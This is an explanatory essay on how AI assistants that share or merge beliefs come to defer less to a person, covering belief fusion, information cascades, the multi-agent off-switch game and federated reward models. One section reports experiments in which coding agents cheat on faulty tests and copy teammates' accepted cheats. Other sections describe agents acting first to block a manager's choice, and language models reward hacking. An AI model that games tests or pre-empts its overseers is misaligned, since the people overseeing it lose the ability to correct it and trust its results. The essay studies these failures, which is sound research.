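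A perfectly rational agent without such a record would allow for the possible overlap. *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and comes up on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Two agents each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads and announce a 90% probability that the coin favours heads. They should then move to 94%. Comparing records would put them at 90% if they had seen the same flip and at 99% if they had seen different ones. Funk and colleagues' remedy gives one of these two exact answers, while the 94% is an average for agents that cannot find out whether they saw the same flip.

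### Caution when the overlap is unknown

The usual safeguard is *covariance intersection*, which combines two estimates by averaging their precisions instead of adding them:

1/σ² = ω/σ_a² + (1 − ω)/σ_b²

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. For Gaussian beliefs this is logarithmic pooling. In the example above, both agents have precision 2, so the result is 2 for every ω, and it stays at 2 no matter how often they repeat the exchange.

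*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates why this is safer with two estimates of variance 1. If their errors are independent, combining them gives a variance of 0.5. If one estimate is a copy of the other, the variance should remain 1. Covariance intersection never reports less than the true error variance, whatever the correlation, provided that no agent understates its own variance. In *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove that no other linear rule can guarantee this with a smaller bound for two estimates. They also give a counterexample suggesting that better rules may exist for three or more estimates.

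The condition about each agent's own variance matters for deference. When the agents estimate a single number, choosing ω to minimize the variance puts all the weight on the more confident agent. If that agent is confident because it has already counted its evidence several times, covariance intersection passes its mistake on to the others.

Covariance intersection can also be much too cautious. *State Estimation* (2026) calls its estimates pessimistic because it treats all the data as totally correlated. If ten agents each made an independent observation of 0.4, their correct precision would be 11, and they should act without asking a person with β = 0.5. With covariance intersection, their precision stays at 2 and they wait for her decision. This loses about 0.09 on average, a quarter of the action's value, because she sometimes refuses an action that would have been good for her. A designer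 might accept that loss to keep the person in control, but the person would also have to answer many questions that the agents could have answered together.

Agents can be less cautious if they know something about how their errors are related. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2025) discusses a version of covariance intersection that separates each error into a part known to be independent and a part whose correlation is unknown. If two estimates each have variance 1, and half of that variance comes from independent error, the combined variance is 0.75, compared with 0.5 if the errors were fully independent and 1 if the estimates were copies.

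Funk and colleagues instead weight each estimated quantity separately. Suppose the calendar assistant's estimates have a variance of 1 for how much the woman values certain friendships and 3 for her taste in furniture, while the flat assistant's have variances of 4 and 1. If the two preferences are independent, the assistants can use a separate weight for each and reach a variance of 1 for both. A single weight chosen to minimize the total variance gives about 1.5 for friendships and 1.6 for furniture. In a simulation with 16 agents tracking 20 moving targets, separate weights reduced the average error by 33% compared with ordinary covariance intersection.

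### Beliefs that travel through a network

With more than two agents, a belief can return to its source by a long route. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this in 1974. In each round, every agent replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours':

μᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ μⱼ(t)

where Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If every agent can reach every other through the network and gives some weight to itself, all estimates converge to Σ vᵢμᵢ(0). The influences vᵢ add up to 1 and satisfy vⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢTᵢⱼ, so an agent is influential if influential agents listen to it.

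If the money and flat assistants talk only to the calendar assistant, which talks to both, and each gives equal weight to every estimate it has, including its own, the calendar assistant has an influence of 3/7 and the others have 2/7 each. This happens even if all three have equally good evidence. In a group of a hundred assistants with the same arrangement, the calendar assistant still has an influence of about a third. If the assistants' errors are independent, the group's final estimate is only as accurate as an equal average of 8.5 observations, and adding more assistants would never raise this number above 9.

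In 2003, Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel introduced the term *persuasion bias* for an agent's failure to recognize repetition, which leads it to treat each report as new information even if it has already heard or said the same thing. As in DeGroot's model, an agent's influence then depends on its position in the network as well as its accuracy.

DeGroot's model describes the agents' estimates but not how sure they are. Whether the agents defer depends on what they do with their variances. Suppose three agents have means of 0.9, 0.3 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, and β is 0.5. The first acts and the others wait. If they average their means equally and keep their variances, all three have a mean of 0.4 and wait, although their pooled observations would justify acting. If they also add up their precisions each time they hear from one another, they soon all act, as in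 the example of double counting.

In 2012, Ali Jadbabaie, Pooya Molavi, Alvaro Sandroni and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi studied agents that exchange beliefs and also receive a new private observation each round. Each agent updates on its own observation by Bayes' rule and then averages the result with its neighbours' latest beliefs. This is *non-Bayesian social learning*, because the agents do not work out what their neighbours must have seen. They all still learn the truth under fairly weak conditions: information can travel between any two agents, at least one agent starts with some belief in the truth, and for every false hypothesis at least one agent can observe evidence against it. An agent can therefore lose its uncertainty about a preference it could never have inferred from its own observations.

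Anusha Lalitha, Tara Javidi and Anand Sarwate later derived the speed for agents that average the logarithms of their beliefs. In the long run, the probability of a false hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at the rate

Σ vᵢDᵢ

where Dᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between agent i's observations under the truth and under the false hypothesis. If the agents pooled their observations, the rate would be the plain sum of the Dᵢ. With equal influence, n agents that average therefore learn n times more slowly than n agents that pool.

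Suppose the woman wants the furniture gone, and each of three assistants gets a daily hint that is right three times in four. At the average rate these hints add evidence, the assistants would move from odds of 3 to 1 to odds of 108 to 1 in about two days by pooling, or in six to seven days by averaging. If only the calendar assistant gets hints, and its influence is 3/7, averaging would take all three to the same odds in about fifteen days. As long as informative observations keep arriving, averaging delays the loss of uncertainty but doesn't prevent it.

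### Inferring beliefs from choices

An agent learns less from seeing another agent's action than from hearing its probability, but an action taken without asking can still reveal a lot. If the woman answers wrongly one time in ten, clearing the unit without asking her makes sense only at odds above 18 to 1. So if the money assistant sees a colleague with the same 3-to-1 prior clear the unit without asking, it can infer that the colleague's evidence multiplied the odds by at least 6. If the colleague had been unable to ask, clearing the unit would have shown only that its odds were above 2 to 1, which the prior already implied. The inference fails if the colleague didn't ask for some other reason, such as not being programmed to.

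When agents choose one after another, their choices can stop revealing their private information. Abhijit Banerjee described this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, who named it an *information cascade*. Suppose a type of action is worth 1 or −1 to a person with equal probability. Each agent has a private hint about the value that is right two times in three, sees what earlier agents chose, and decides whether to take the action.

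The first agent follows its hint. If the second agent's hint disagrees, its evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume it follows its own hint. The first two choices therefore show both hints. If both agents act, the odds that the action is good are 2 × 2, or 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. A third agent with a hint against acting still has odds of 2 to 1 in favour, so it acts too. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third's choice, because the third would have acted with either hint, so the fourth is in the same position. The belief based on the visible choices stays at 0.8 forever, and every later agent acts.

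One cascade in five settles on the wrong choice. If a hundred agents pooled their hints instead, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. The agents in a cascade therefore keep much more of their uncertainty than agents that share data, but their behaviour doesn't show it, because they can only act or not act.

This uncertainty becomes useful if agents can wait for the person's answer. Suppose she never errs, and asking her lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2. After the first agent sees its hint, it expects her answer to raise its payoff by 1/3, so it asks. If the other agents can see her decision, they know the truth and can follow it. If they see only that the first agent asked, they learn nothing, because it would have asked with either hint, and each of them asks in turn. No wrong cascade starts in either case.

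If asking costs 0.4, the first agent decides alone. The second still asks if its hint disagrees with the first agent's choice, because the odds are then even and her answer is worth 0.5. If the other agents see her decision, a wrong cascade starts only when the first two hints are both wrong, so its probability falls from one in five to one in nine. If asking costs more than 0.5, nobody asks and the original cascade returns. For an action worth 1 or −1, the value of asking falls by her error rate, which deters agents as much as an added cost of the same size would. Because she can be wrong, her answer also no longer settles the question for the other agents.

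A designer can also introduce the option to ask after a cascade has started. The agents then learn from each other's choices again, until even an agent with a contrary hint would not ask. Suppose the visible choices favour the action by 4 to 1 and asking lowers an agent's payoff by 0.15. An agent with a contrary hint values her answer at 1/3 and asks, while one with a supporting hint values it at 1/9 and acts, so their choices reveal their hints. If two more agents act without asking, the odds rise to 16 to 1. A contrary hint then leaves an agent at 8 to 1, where the answer is worth only 1/9. That agent also acts without asking, and the cascade resumes with the belief at 0.94.

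### Cheating that spreads between agents

Language-model agents also copy each other's choices, though not always for the reasons in this model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat, submit honest code that failed, or report the problem.

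When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. These results come from one OpenAI model, but an accepted cheat also increased cheating in the other OpenAI models and in two small open models.

An agent could reasonably take acceptance as evidence that the people running the system tolerate the cheat. Some of the results fit this explanation. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In one of the open models, Vaid also measured internal activity associated with being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35.

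But evidence about people's wishes can't explain all the copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. A rejection should make an agent more confident that cheating is unwelcome, yet 34% of the agents that saw these cheats went on to cheat. Vaid's other explanation is that a cheat shows agents a method that works, whatever its label. The experiments are therefore good evidence that conduct spreads, but they don't show that the agents became surer about what people want, since the instructions had already left little doubt about that.

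Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, cheating did carry over to a new problem within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

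In theory, a cascade is easy to overturn because it rests on only two hints. In Vaid's teams, a warning from an honest agent also worked well when the cheat had no label, and only 20% of agents cheated. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were of one kind, so the rates may be quite different in other settings. They also depended heavily on the model. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The OpenAI model that Vaid used in most of the experiments could also have reported the test, but it nearly always copied the cheat.

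## Group decisions about whether to wait for a person

Agents can affect each other's decisions without exchanging information. Suppose the woman's money assistant could get rid of the old sofa in her storage unit, and the flat assistant could sell the one in her living room. She might be glad of either, but if both go ahead, she will have no sofa. So whether the money assistant should ask her first depends on what it expects the flat assistant to do.

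Agrawal and colleagues model such situations with the *multi-agent off-switch game*. Each agent has its own action, and all agents choose at the same time whether to act, wait or switch themselves off. A person then chooses among the combinations of actions the agents have left open. For example, if agent 1 acts and agent 2 waits, she can choose action 1 alone or both actions. She chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(value/β), which extends the error pattern of the original game to more than two options.

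With two agents, the true payoff is u₁ if only the first action happens, u₂ if only the second happens, f(u₁, u₂) if both happen, and 0 if neither does. Everyone receives the same payoff. The agents are unsure about u₁ and u₂ and may hold different beliefs about them, but each knows what the other believes.

A combination of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent expects to gain by changing only its own choice. An agent is *individually corrigible* if it would wait when all the others switch themselves off, which is the same condition as in the single-agent game. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, every agent expects waiting to turn out at least as well as acting or switching off. Agrawal and colleagues consider only equilibria in which agents don't choose at random.

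### When payoffs add up

Cancelling both an unused gym membership and an unread magazine saves the woman the sum of the two fees, so f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂. When values add like this, if each agent defers on its own, the group defers too. Because e^((u₁+u₂)/β) equals e^(u₁/β) times e^(u₂/β), her choice among the four combinations splits into two separate decisions, one for each action, and she is as likely to err on each as if the other action didn't exist. Agent 2's choice therefore adds the same amount to the value of each of agent 1's three options, so it can't change which is best.

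Agrawal and colleagues prove that when payoffs are additive, a group is corrigible exactly when each of its members is. This holds for any number of agents and any beliefs. If every agent would strictly prefer to wait if it were acting alone, the only equilibrium is for all of them to wait. A designer could then apply the earlier results on pooled evidence to each action separately.

### When they don't

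For other payoffs, Agrawal and colleagues use the *marginal contribution* of an agent's action, meaning how much it adds to what the others are already doing. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's marginal contribution is

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

If agent 2 acts and agent 1 waits, the person chooses between f(u₁, u₂) and u₂. Subtracting u₂ from both leaves a choice between z and 0, as in the single-agent game with z in place of U. So in this case agent 1 waits exactly when a single agent with the same belief about its action's value would.

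Suppose two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, perhaps because one van can do both jobs. If β is 1 and agent 1's belief about u₁ has mean 0.4 and variance 1, agent 1 waits when alone, since 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. If agent 2 acts, the mean of agent 1's marginal contribution rises to 0.55, above the threshold, so agent 1 acts too.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because even a small departure from it can break the link between individual and group corrigibility. They also report failures with several other payoff functions, including weighted sums, maxima and minima. But a small departure matters only for agents that are close to the threshold. If the extra value is 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.3 still waits when the other acts.

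These failures also happen only if the person sometimes makes mistakes. If she always chose the best available option, waiting could never be worse than acting or switching off, because she would still have every option that either would have left her. Agrawal and colleagues point this out for agents that know u₁ and u₂. It holds for every possible pair of values, so it must also hold on average for agents that are unsure of them.

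### Two advertising campaigns

In their main example, each of two agents controls an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the joint payoff is

f(u₁, u₂) = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂

Each agent believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with a variance of 1 in each case, and β is 1. Agrawal and colleagues calculate these expected payoffs, with agent 1's estimate first in each cell:

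| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

The two estimates in a cell differ only because the agents have different beliefs. If either agent scraps its campaign, the other is in the same position as the single agent in the earlier advertising example and prefers to wait, so both are individually corrigible.

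If both wait, agent 1 expects a payoff of 0.39 and agent 2 expects 0.40. But agent 1 can raise its expected payoff to 0.41 by launching, because this prevents the manager from running campaign 2 alone, which agent 1 expects would lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. The only equilibrium is for both to launch, even though each agent expects to do much better if both wait.

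Neither agent goes back to waiting, because each expects its launch to add more than its threshold. If agent 2 launches, agent 1 adds 0.4(u₁ − u₂), because its campaign takes over 40% of the budget. Agent 1 expects this to be worth 0.384, and its threshold is 0.16 for a variance of 0.32. Agent 2 expects to add 0.576, and its threshold is 0.36. A better manager would raise both thresholds. If β were below 0.625, agent 2 would wait even if agent 1 launched, so both launching would no longer be an equilibrium.

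The result also depends on the agents choosing at the same time. Suppose agent 1 has to commit first and agent 2 can see its choice. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 will too, and agent 1 expects −0.10. If agent 1 waits, agent 2 prefers waiting (0.40) to launching (0.39), and agent 1 expects 0.39. Both therefore wait, though neither has changed its beliefs about the campaigns. This works only if agent 1 can't change its mind after agent 2 has chosen. If agent 2 chose first, it would launch, and agent 1 would then launch too.

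### What happens when the agents share what they know

To see how sharing affects deference here, which Agrawal and colleagues leave open, the following calculation keeps their payoffs and changes only the beliefs.

Suppose the agents combine their beliefs by logarithmic pooling with equal weights. Both then believe that each campaign is worth 0 on average, with a variance of 1. They now agree on every expected payoff, so each cell needs only one number:

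| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Agent 1 waits | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

For example, if agent 2 launches and agent 1 waits, the manager decides whether to allow a marginal contribution with mean 0 and variance 0.32. She is more likely to allow it when it is positive, so waiting is worth 0.07.

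Waiting is now each agent's best choice whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to wait, and the group is corrigible again. Neither agent has become less sure about either campaign, but they no longer disagree about which is better, so neither has a reason to launch first to keep the manager from choosing the other campaign.

If the agents had a common prior and independent evidence, combining them correctly would also reduce the variance, to somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Waiting would still be best with both means at 0, although the agents would gain less from it. But evidence will rarely leave both means at exactly 0. For other shared means μ₁ and μ₂, with variance v for each campaign, the marginal contribution principle gives these conditions when β is 1:

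- If agent 2 launches, agent 1 waits when |μ₁ − μ₂| ≤ 0.4v.
- If agent 1 launches, agent 2 waits when |μ₁ − μ₂| ≤ 0.6v.
- If the other agent scraps its campaign, an agent waits when its own campaign's mean is within v/2 of 0.

All these limits shrink in proportion to the variance. The last column below gives the equilibrium if the agents' shared means stay at 0.15 for campaign 1 and 0.05 for campaign 2 as they pool more evidence.

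| Variance v | Limit on the mean when alone | Limit on the gap for agent 1 | Limit on the gap for agent 2 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | both wait |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | both wait |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | agent 1 launches, agent 2 waits |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | agent 1 launches, agent 2 scraps its campaign |

At a variance of 0.2, the manager can still decide whether to add campaign 2, but she can no longer stop campaign 1. At 0.1, the agents run campaign 1 alone without asking her anything, although they still think there is a 32% chance that it will lose money.

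Sharing therefore has two opposite effects on whether this group waits for a person. Each agent initially thought its own campaign was better by 0.96, and agreement removes the part of that gap that came from their different views. But further evidence reduces the variance, and eventually even a small real difference between the campaigns ends deference. How long the agents wait before that happens depends on how much the campaigns really differ.

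### Disagreement that shared data do not remove

The first effect depends on why the agents disagreed. In the example, each knows the other's belief, and both know this. By the reasoning behind Aumann's theorem, agents with a common prior could not disagree under those conditions. So the two agents must either have started from different priors or not treat each other's beliefs as evidence.

Suppose their beliefs in the example are their priors, and they then see the same n observations of each campaign, each with noise variance 1. The variance of their beliefs falls to 1/(n + 1), and the part of the gap that comes from their priors falls to 0.96/(n + 1). If the data favour neither campaign, each agent still thinks its own is better by 0.96 times the variance, which is above both limits, so it remains an equilibrium for both to launch however much data they share.

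Data that favour campaign 1 can make agent 2 willing to wait when agent 1 launches, but they also make agent 1 more confident in launching. No set of shared observations can make each agent willing to wait when the other launches. The agents have to combine their beliefs or adopt a common prior to restore deference in this case. A designer who gives them the same records but doesn't change their priors may make them less uncertain without making them agree.

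### Agents that already hold the same belief

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied an earlier two-agent version of the off-switch game. Each agent chooses between two moves or asks a person to choose for it. The person follows a fixed rule rather than responding strategically to the agents. In the main version, both agents share beliefs about which of two games they are playing and how often the person is right. She picks the best option left open to her when she is right and the worst when she is wrong. The paper's definition of a corrigible group is stricter than that of Agrawal and colleagues because it requires that the only equilibrium be the one in which both agents ask.

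One pair of games could represent two industrial robots that must each process either resource A or resource B. In the first game, the payoff is 4 if robot 1 takes A and robot 2 takes B, and 1 if they do the reverse. In the second game, these two payoffs are swapped. In both games, the payoff is 3 if both robots take A and 2 if both take B. Each robot has one best move in each game regardless of what the other does, so the robots are unsure only about which game they are playing.

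If they consider both games equally likely, it follows from these payoffs that both asking is an equilibrium when the person is right at least two times in three. If she is less reliable, a robot does better to take A itself, which guards against her choosing the worst assignment. More generally, if r is the probability of the likelier game, she must be right with a probability of at least

2r / (1 + r)

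Once the robots are 80% sure which game they are in, the person has to be right 89% of the time for them to keep asking her. When they are 95% sure, she has to be right 97% of the time. Since the robots agree from the start, further shared evidence can only reduce their uncertainty, so she has to be more and more reliable.

The behaviour is harder to predict if the second game is one of conflict, in which each agent's best move depends on the other's and no pair of fixed moves is stable. Dable-Heath and colleagues computed the equilibria for different beliefs and error rates. For some combinations, an agent asks more often as the person becomes less reliable. Training the supervisors better could then lead agents to consult them less. Both agents still always ask over some range of beliefs and error rates.

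Dable-Heath and colleagues also studied an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker. Only the defender can ask a person for help. The attacker doesn't know about the person, who sees the attacker's move before advising the defender. As in the single-agent game, if the person is always right, the defender asks her whenever it is unsure which of its own moves is better, and it can't gain by asking a person who chooses at random. The result for a person who is always right also holds for any number of attackers and moves.

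All these results assume fixed beliefs. Dable-Heath and colleagues ask whether agents that learn could "'learn their way' out of the corrigibility region", and leave the question to further work. In the two-robot example, the formula suggests they could, unless the person never errs.

### Agents that serve different people

So far, all the agents have wanted what is best for the same person or firm. Suppose instead that the two advertising campaigns promote brands with different owners, who share a budget. The first owner's payoff has a mean of 0.48 if only campaign 1 runs and −0.48 if only campaign 2 runs. For the second owner, the numbers are reversed. Each agent serves one owner, and if the agent waits, that owner decides whether that agent's campaign runs. Both agents know these numbers.

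When the other agent launches, each agent faces the same comparison between launching and waiting as in the original example. Agent 1 expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from waiting, and agent 2 expects 0.10 and 0.03, so both launching is still an equilibrium. But the agents now have the same beliefs and differ only in whom they serve, and exchanging information can't reduce that difference. More evidence would only reduce the variance and make both surer that they should launch.

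*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines *delegation games*, a more general version of this problem in which each person has one agent and only the agents act. In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. Each car does better by its own objective on the motorway, even if the other car takes it too, so both take it. Their average payoff would be higher if they took different roads. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the people's losses from such choices can be almost as large as the payoffs allow, even if every agent has exactly its own person's preferences and pursues them perfectly, and the game has only one equilibrium. Making each agent corrigible to its own person therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for the people together.

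One manager could at least settle a conflict between two agents that both asked her. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) points out that agents of independent people have nobody with this authority, so the people have to reach an agreement, set a rule in advance or accept an arbiter. In the protocol it proposes, agents announce what they intend to do, and a coordinator reports conflicts before anyone acts. If nobody resolves a conflict in time, the coordinator blocks further changes to whatever is in dispute. In the protocol's strictest mode, agents may not change anything without authorisation. An agent then can't gain by moving first, however sure it is, but the people have to trust the coordinator.

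People with different interests also have reasons to mislead the agents. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider one agent that watches several people and then acts for all of them. A person in an ordinary assistance game gains by showing her preferences honestly, but with several people she may gain by exaggerating them, so that the agent gives her more of what she wants. They use a theorem from voting theory to show how hard this is to prevent. If people care mainly about what the agent does later, no deterministic rule gives everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, unless the rule allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide.

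They illustrate this with two simulated people moving around a grid. When the two had similar preferences, the second person did best by following her own. When their preferences conflicted, she could do better by taking a worse route to shift what the agent inferred. A follow-up, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), finds that people reveal their preferences honestly if they have to earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions, because misleading the agent then loses them too much reward.

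Agents that pool observations of different people would have to allow for people changing what they say when they know it will be shared. If a woman and her flatmate each have an assistant and the two assistants share their records, her remark that she can't stand his armchair may be sincere or may be an attempt to get rid of the chair. Her own assistant has little reason to doubt her when she talks only to it, but once she knows that his assistant will hear the remark too, it is weaker evidence for both assistants.

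## Sharing and merging learned models

Assistants can also send each other a *reward model*, usually a neural network that predicts how much a person would like a given outcome. The recipient can apply it to decisions the sender never considered. The uncertainty it conveys depends on what the sender transmits. A *point estimate* is a single set of values for the network's parameters. An *ensemble* is several such sets, usually from separate training runs. An *approximate posterior* describes a distribution over the parameters, often by its mean and variance.

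### What a best estimate leaves out

Before the money assistant received its colleagues' reports, it believed that clearing the storage unit was worth 4 to the woman with probability 3/4 and −8 with probability 1/4. Suppose it passes this belief on to a new assistant that knows nothing else about her. Suppose also that she never makes mistakes.

| What the money assistant sends | Expected value of clearing the unit | Value of asking her |
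|---|---|---|
| The likelier hypothesis | 4 | 0 |
| The average of the two | 1 | 0 |
| Both hypotheses with their probabilities | 1 | 2 |

If the new assistant treats either single number as certain, it clears the unit without asking. The average would lead it to the right choice if it had to decide alone, but it leaves out the possible harm that makes her veto valuable. The new assistant could add its own uncertainty if it knew how much evidence the estimate was based on, but a file of network parameters doesn't include that.

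An ensemble preserves some of the doubt. If the money assistant sends five models, each drawn at random from its belief, there is a 24% chance that none of them predicts harm. In that case, asking looks worthless to the new assistant. Averaged over all possible draws, the new assistant values asking at about 1.4 instead of 2.

### Combining posteriors without sharing data

*Federated learning* trains a common model on data that stay with separate parties. In its simplest Bayesian form, it has four steps:

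1. A server sends n agents the same prior over the model's parameters.
2. Each agent updates the prior on its own data and returns its local posterior.
3. The server multiplies the local posteriors together.
4. The product contains the prior n times, so the server divides by the prior n − 1 times.

The last two steps are the multiplication rule from Koliander and colleagues' survey, so the result equals the posterior from the pooled data if the agents' data are independent given the true parameters. *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors* (Wu, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2022) also covers agents that started from different priors. In that case, the server divides each agent's posterior by that agent's prior and multiplies the result by a common prior. *Federated Learning via Posterior Averaging* (2020) assumes a uniform prior, which makes the fourth step unnecessary.

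A large model's posterior is too complicated to send in full. *BFI* (2026), a software package for research centres that cannot pool their data, therefore has each centre send its most probable parameter values and the curvature of its log posterior at those values. The server treats each posterior as a Gaussian centred on those values, with sharper curvature giving a smaller variance.

If merging the models works, the agents end up as sure of what the woman wants as if they had pooled their records, so keeping the records private does nothing to preserve deference.

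### Why the combined model can be too sure

Forgetting the fourth step double counts the prior, which can end deference when the prior favours one answer. Suppose four agents share a prior for U with mean 0.3 and variance 1, and each observes exactly 0 once, with noise variance 1. With β = 0.5, they wait as long as the posterior mean times the posterior precision is at most 1. This product is 0.3 for the correct posterior, so they wait. If they count the prior four times, it is 1.2 and they act, although none of them has seen evidence in favour of acting.

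Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total amount of data, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected results grows with the number of agents, because each agent has less data and the prior matters more. The gap disappears as the prior becomes very wide. Even a prior that the server counts only once can do harm if it is wrong. Zhang, Zecchin and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Martingale Posterior Sampling*, note that a poor prior can severely damage the accuracy of federated Bayesian networks and their *calibration*, meaning how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Their alternative needs no prior over the parameters. Each agent uploads a small set of learned summaries of its data, and the server repeatedly predicts further data and refits the model. In their experiments, this method had the lowest average calibration error of those that need only one exchange.

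Many federated systems run for several rounds, and the combined posterior from one round becomes the prior for the next. If the agents update on the same data each time, they count the data again, and dividing by the prior doesn't prevent this. For four agents with one observation each and a prior of precision 1, the correct precision is 5:

| Round | Precision if the server divides out the prior | Precision if it doesn't |
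|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 13 | 148 |

Wu and colleagues saw this in small neural networks trained by groups of 4 and 16 agents. After several rounds, the average variance of the parameters was negligible under both rules. Accuracy generally rose over the same rounds, so a designer who monitored only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. *Federated Generalised Variational Inference* (2025) addresses this by giving each agent a local prior called a *cavity distribution*, which is the shared belief with that agent's own earlier contribution removed. With this prior, the precision in the example would stay at 5.

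Engineers sometimes multiply the agents' predictions instead of their beliefs about parameters, since predictions are much smaller. *Calibrated One Round Federated Learning with Bayesian Inference in the Predictive Space* (Hasan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that this makes the combined model systematically overconfident. Suppose the woman accepts four dinner invitations in five, depending on her mood, and ten assistants each correctly give an 80% chance that she will accept the next one. Multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 yields about a million to one, because this method treats the variation in her moods as uncertainty that more assistants can remove. Linear pooling would keep the estimate at 80%, but it is too cautious when the evidence is independent, so the paper uses an adjustable compromise between multiplying and linear pooling.

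A Gaussian approximation can also leave out a possibility entirely. The money assistant's belief about the storage unit has two separate peaks, at 4 and −8. A Gaussian fitted around the higher peak misses the lower one, much as the best estimate did.

Overconfidence is avoidable. *Graph-Enabled Efficient Federated Bayesian Modeling* (2024) describes a method that added participants' data to a health model over 40 updates and stayed close to the posterior from the pooled data throughout. Its estimates fluctuated before settling. For sleep duration, the estimated effect rose between the tenth and twentieth updates, then fell and became more certain.

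### Disagreement as a measure of doubt

For large neural networks, ensembles are a common substitute for a posterior. Most of the experiments come from language-model training, where developers train a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The language model often learns to exploit mistakes in the scores, a problem called *reward hacking*. To detect such mistakes, developers train several reward models on the same preference data with different *random seeds*, which set the starting values of some parameters and the order of the data. If the data don't determine an answer's score, the reward models may score it differently.

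An early test had encouraging results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models from one *pretrained* language model, meaning one that had already learned from a large body of text. A larger reward model played the part of the human judge. They scored each answer by

R = mean − λ × variance

where the mean and variance are over the five predictions and λ sets the penalty for disagreement. They also tried using the lowest of the five scores. When they used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, quality by the judge's standard was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Neither of these cautious scores led to reward hacking in this test.

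The penalty makes a system avoid doubtful answers rather than ask a person about them. An agent could still use the same variance in the off-switch formula, as long as the variance reflects its real doubt.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared reward models built from the same pretrained language model with those built from different ones. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. When the reward models picked the best of 16 new answers, two with different pretrained bases chose differently more than half the time. When a reward model overrated the answer it picked, others with the same base tended to overrate it too.

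Summaries chosen by ensembles with five different bases beat the original language model's output 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles with a common base and 85.3% for single reward models. But using different bases did not prevent every kind of reward hacking. Language models trained on the ensembles' scores wrote about half of their helpful answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers people had preferred were lists. Their summaries became twice as long. When the goal was factual accuracy, they wrote short summaries with few numbers. All members of each ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can represent uncertainty about close calls, but their members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way to answers far from the training data.

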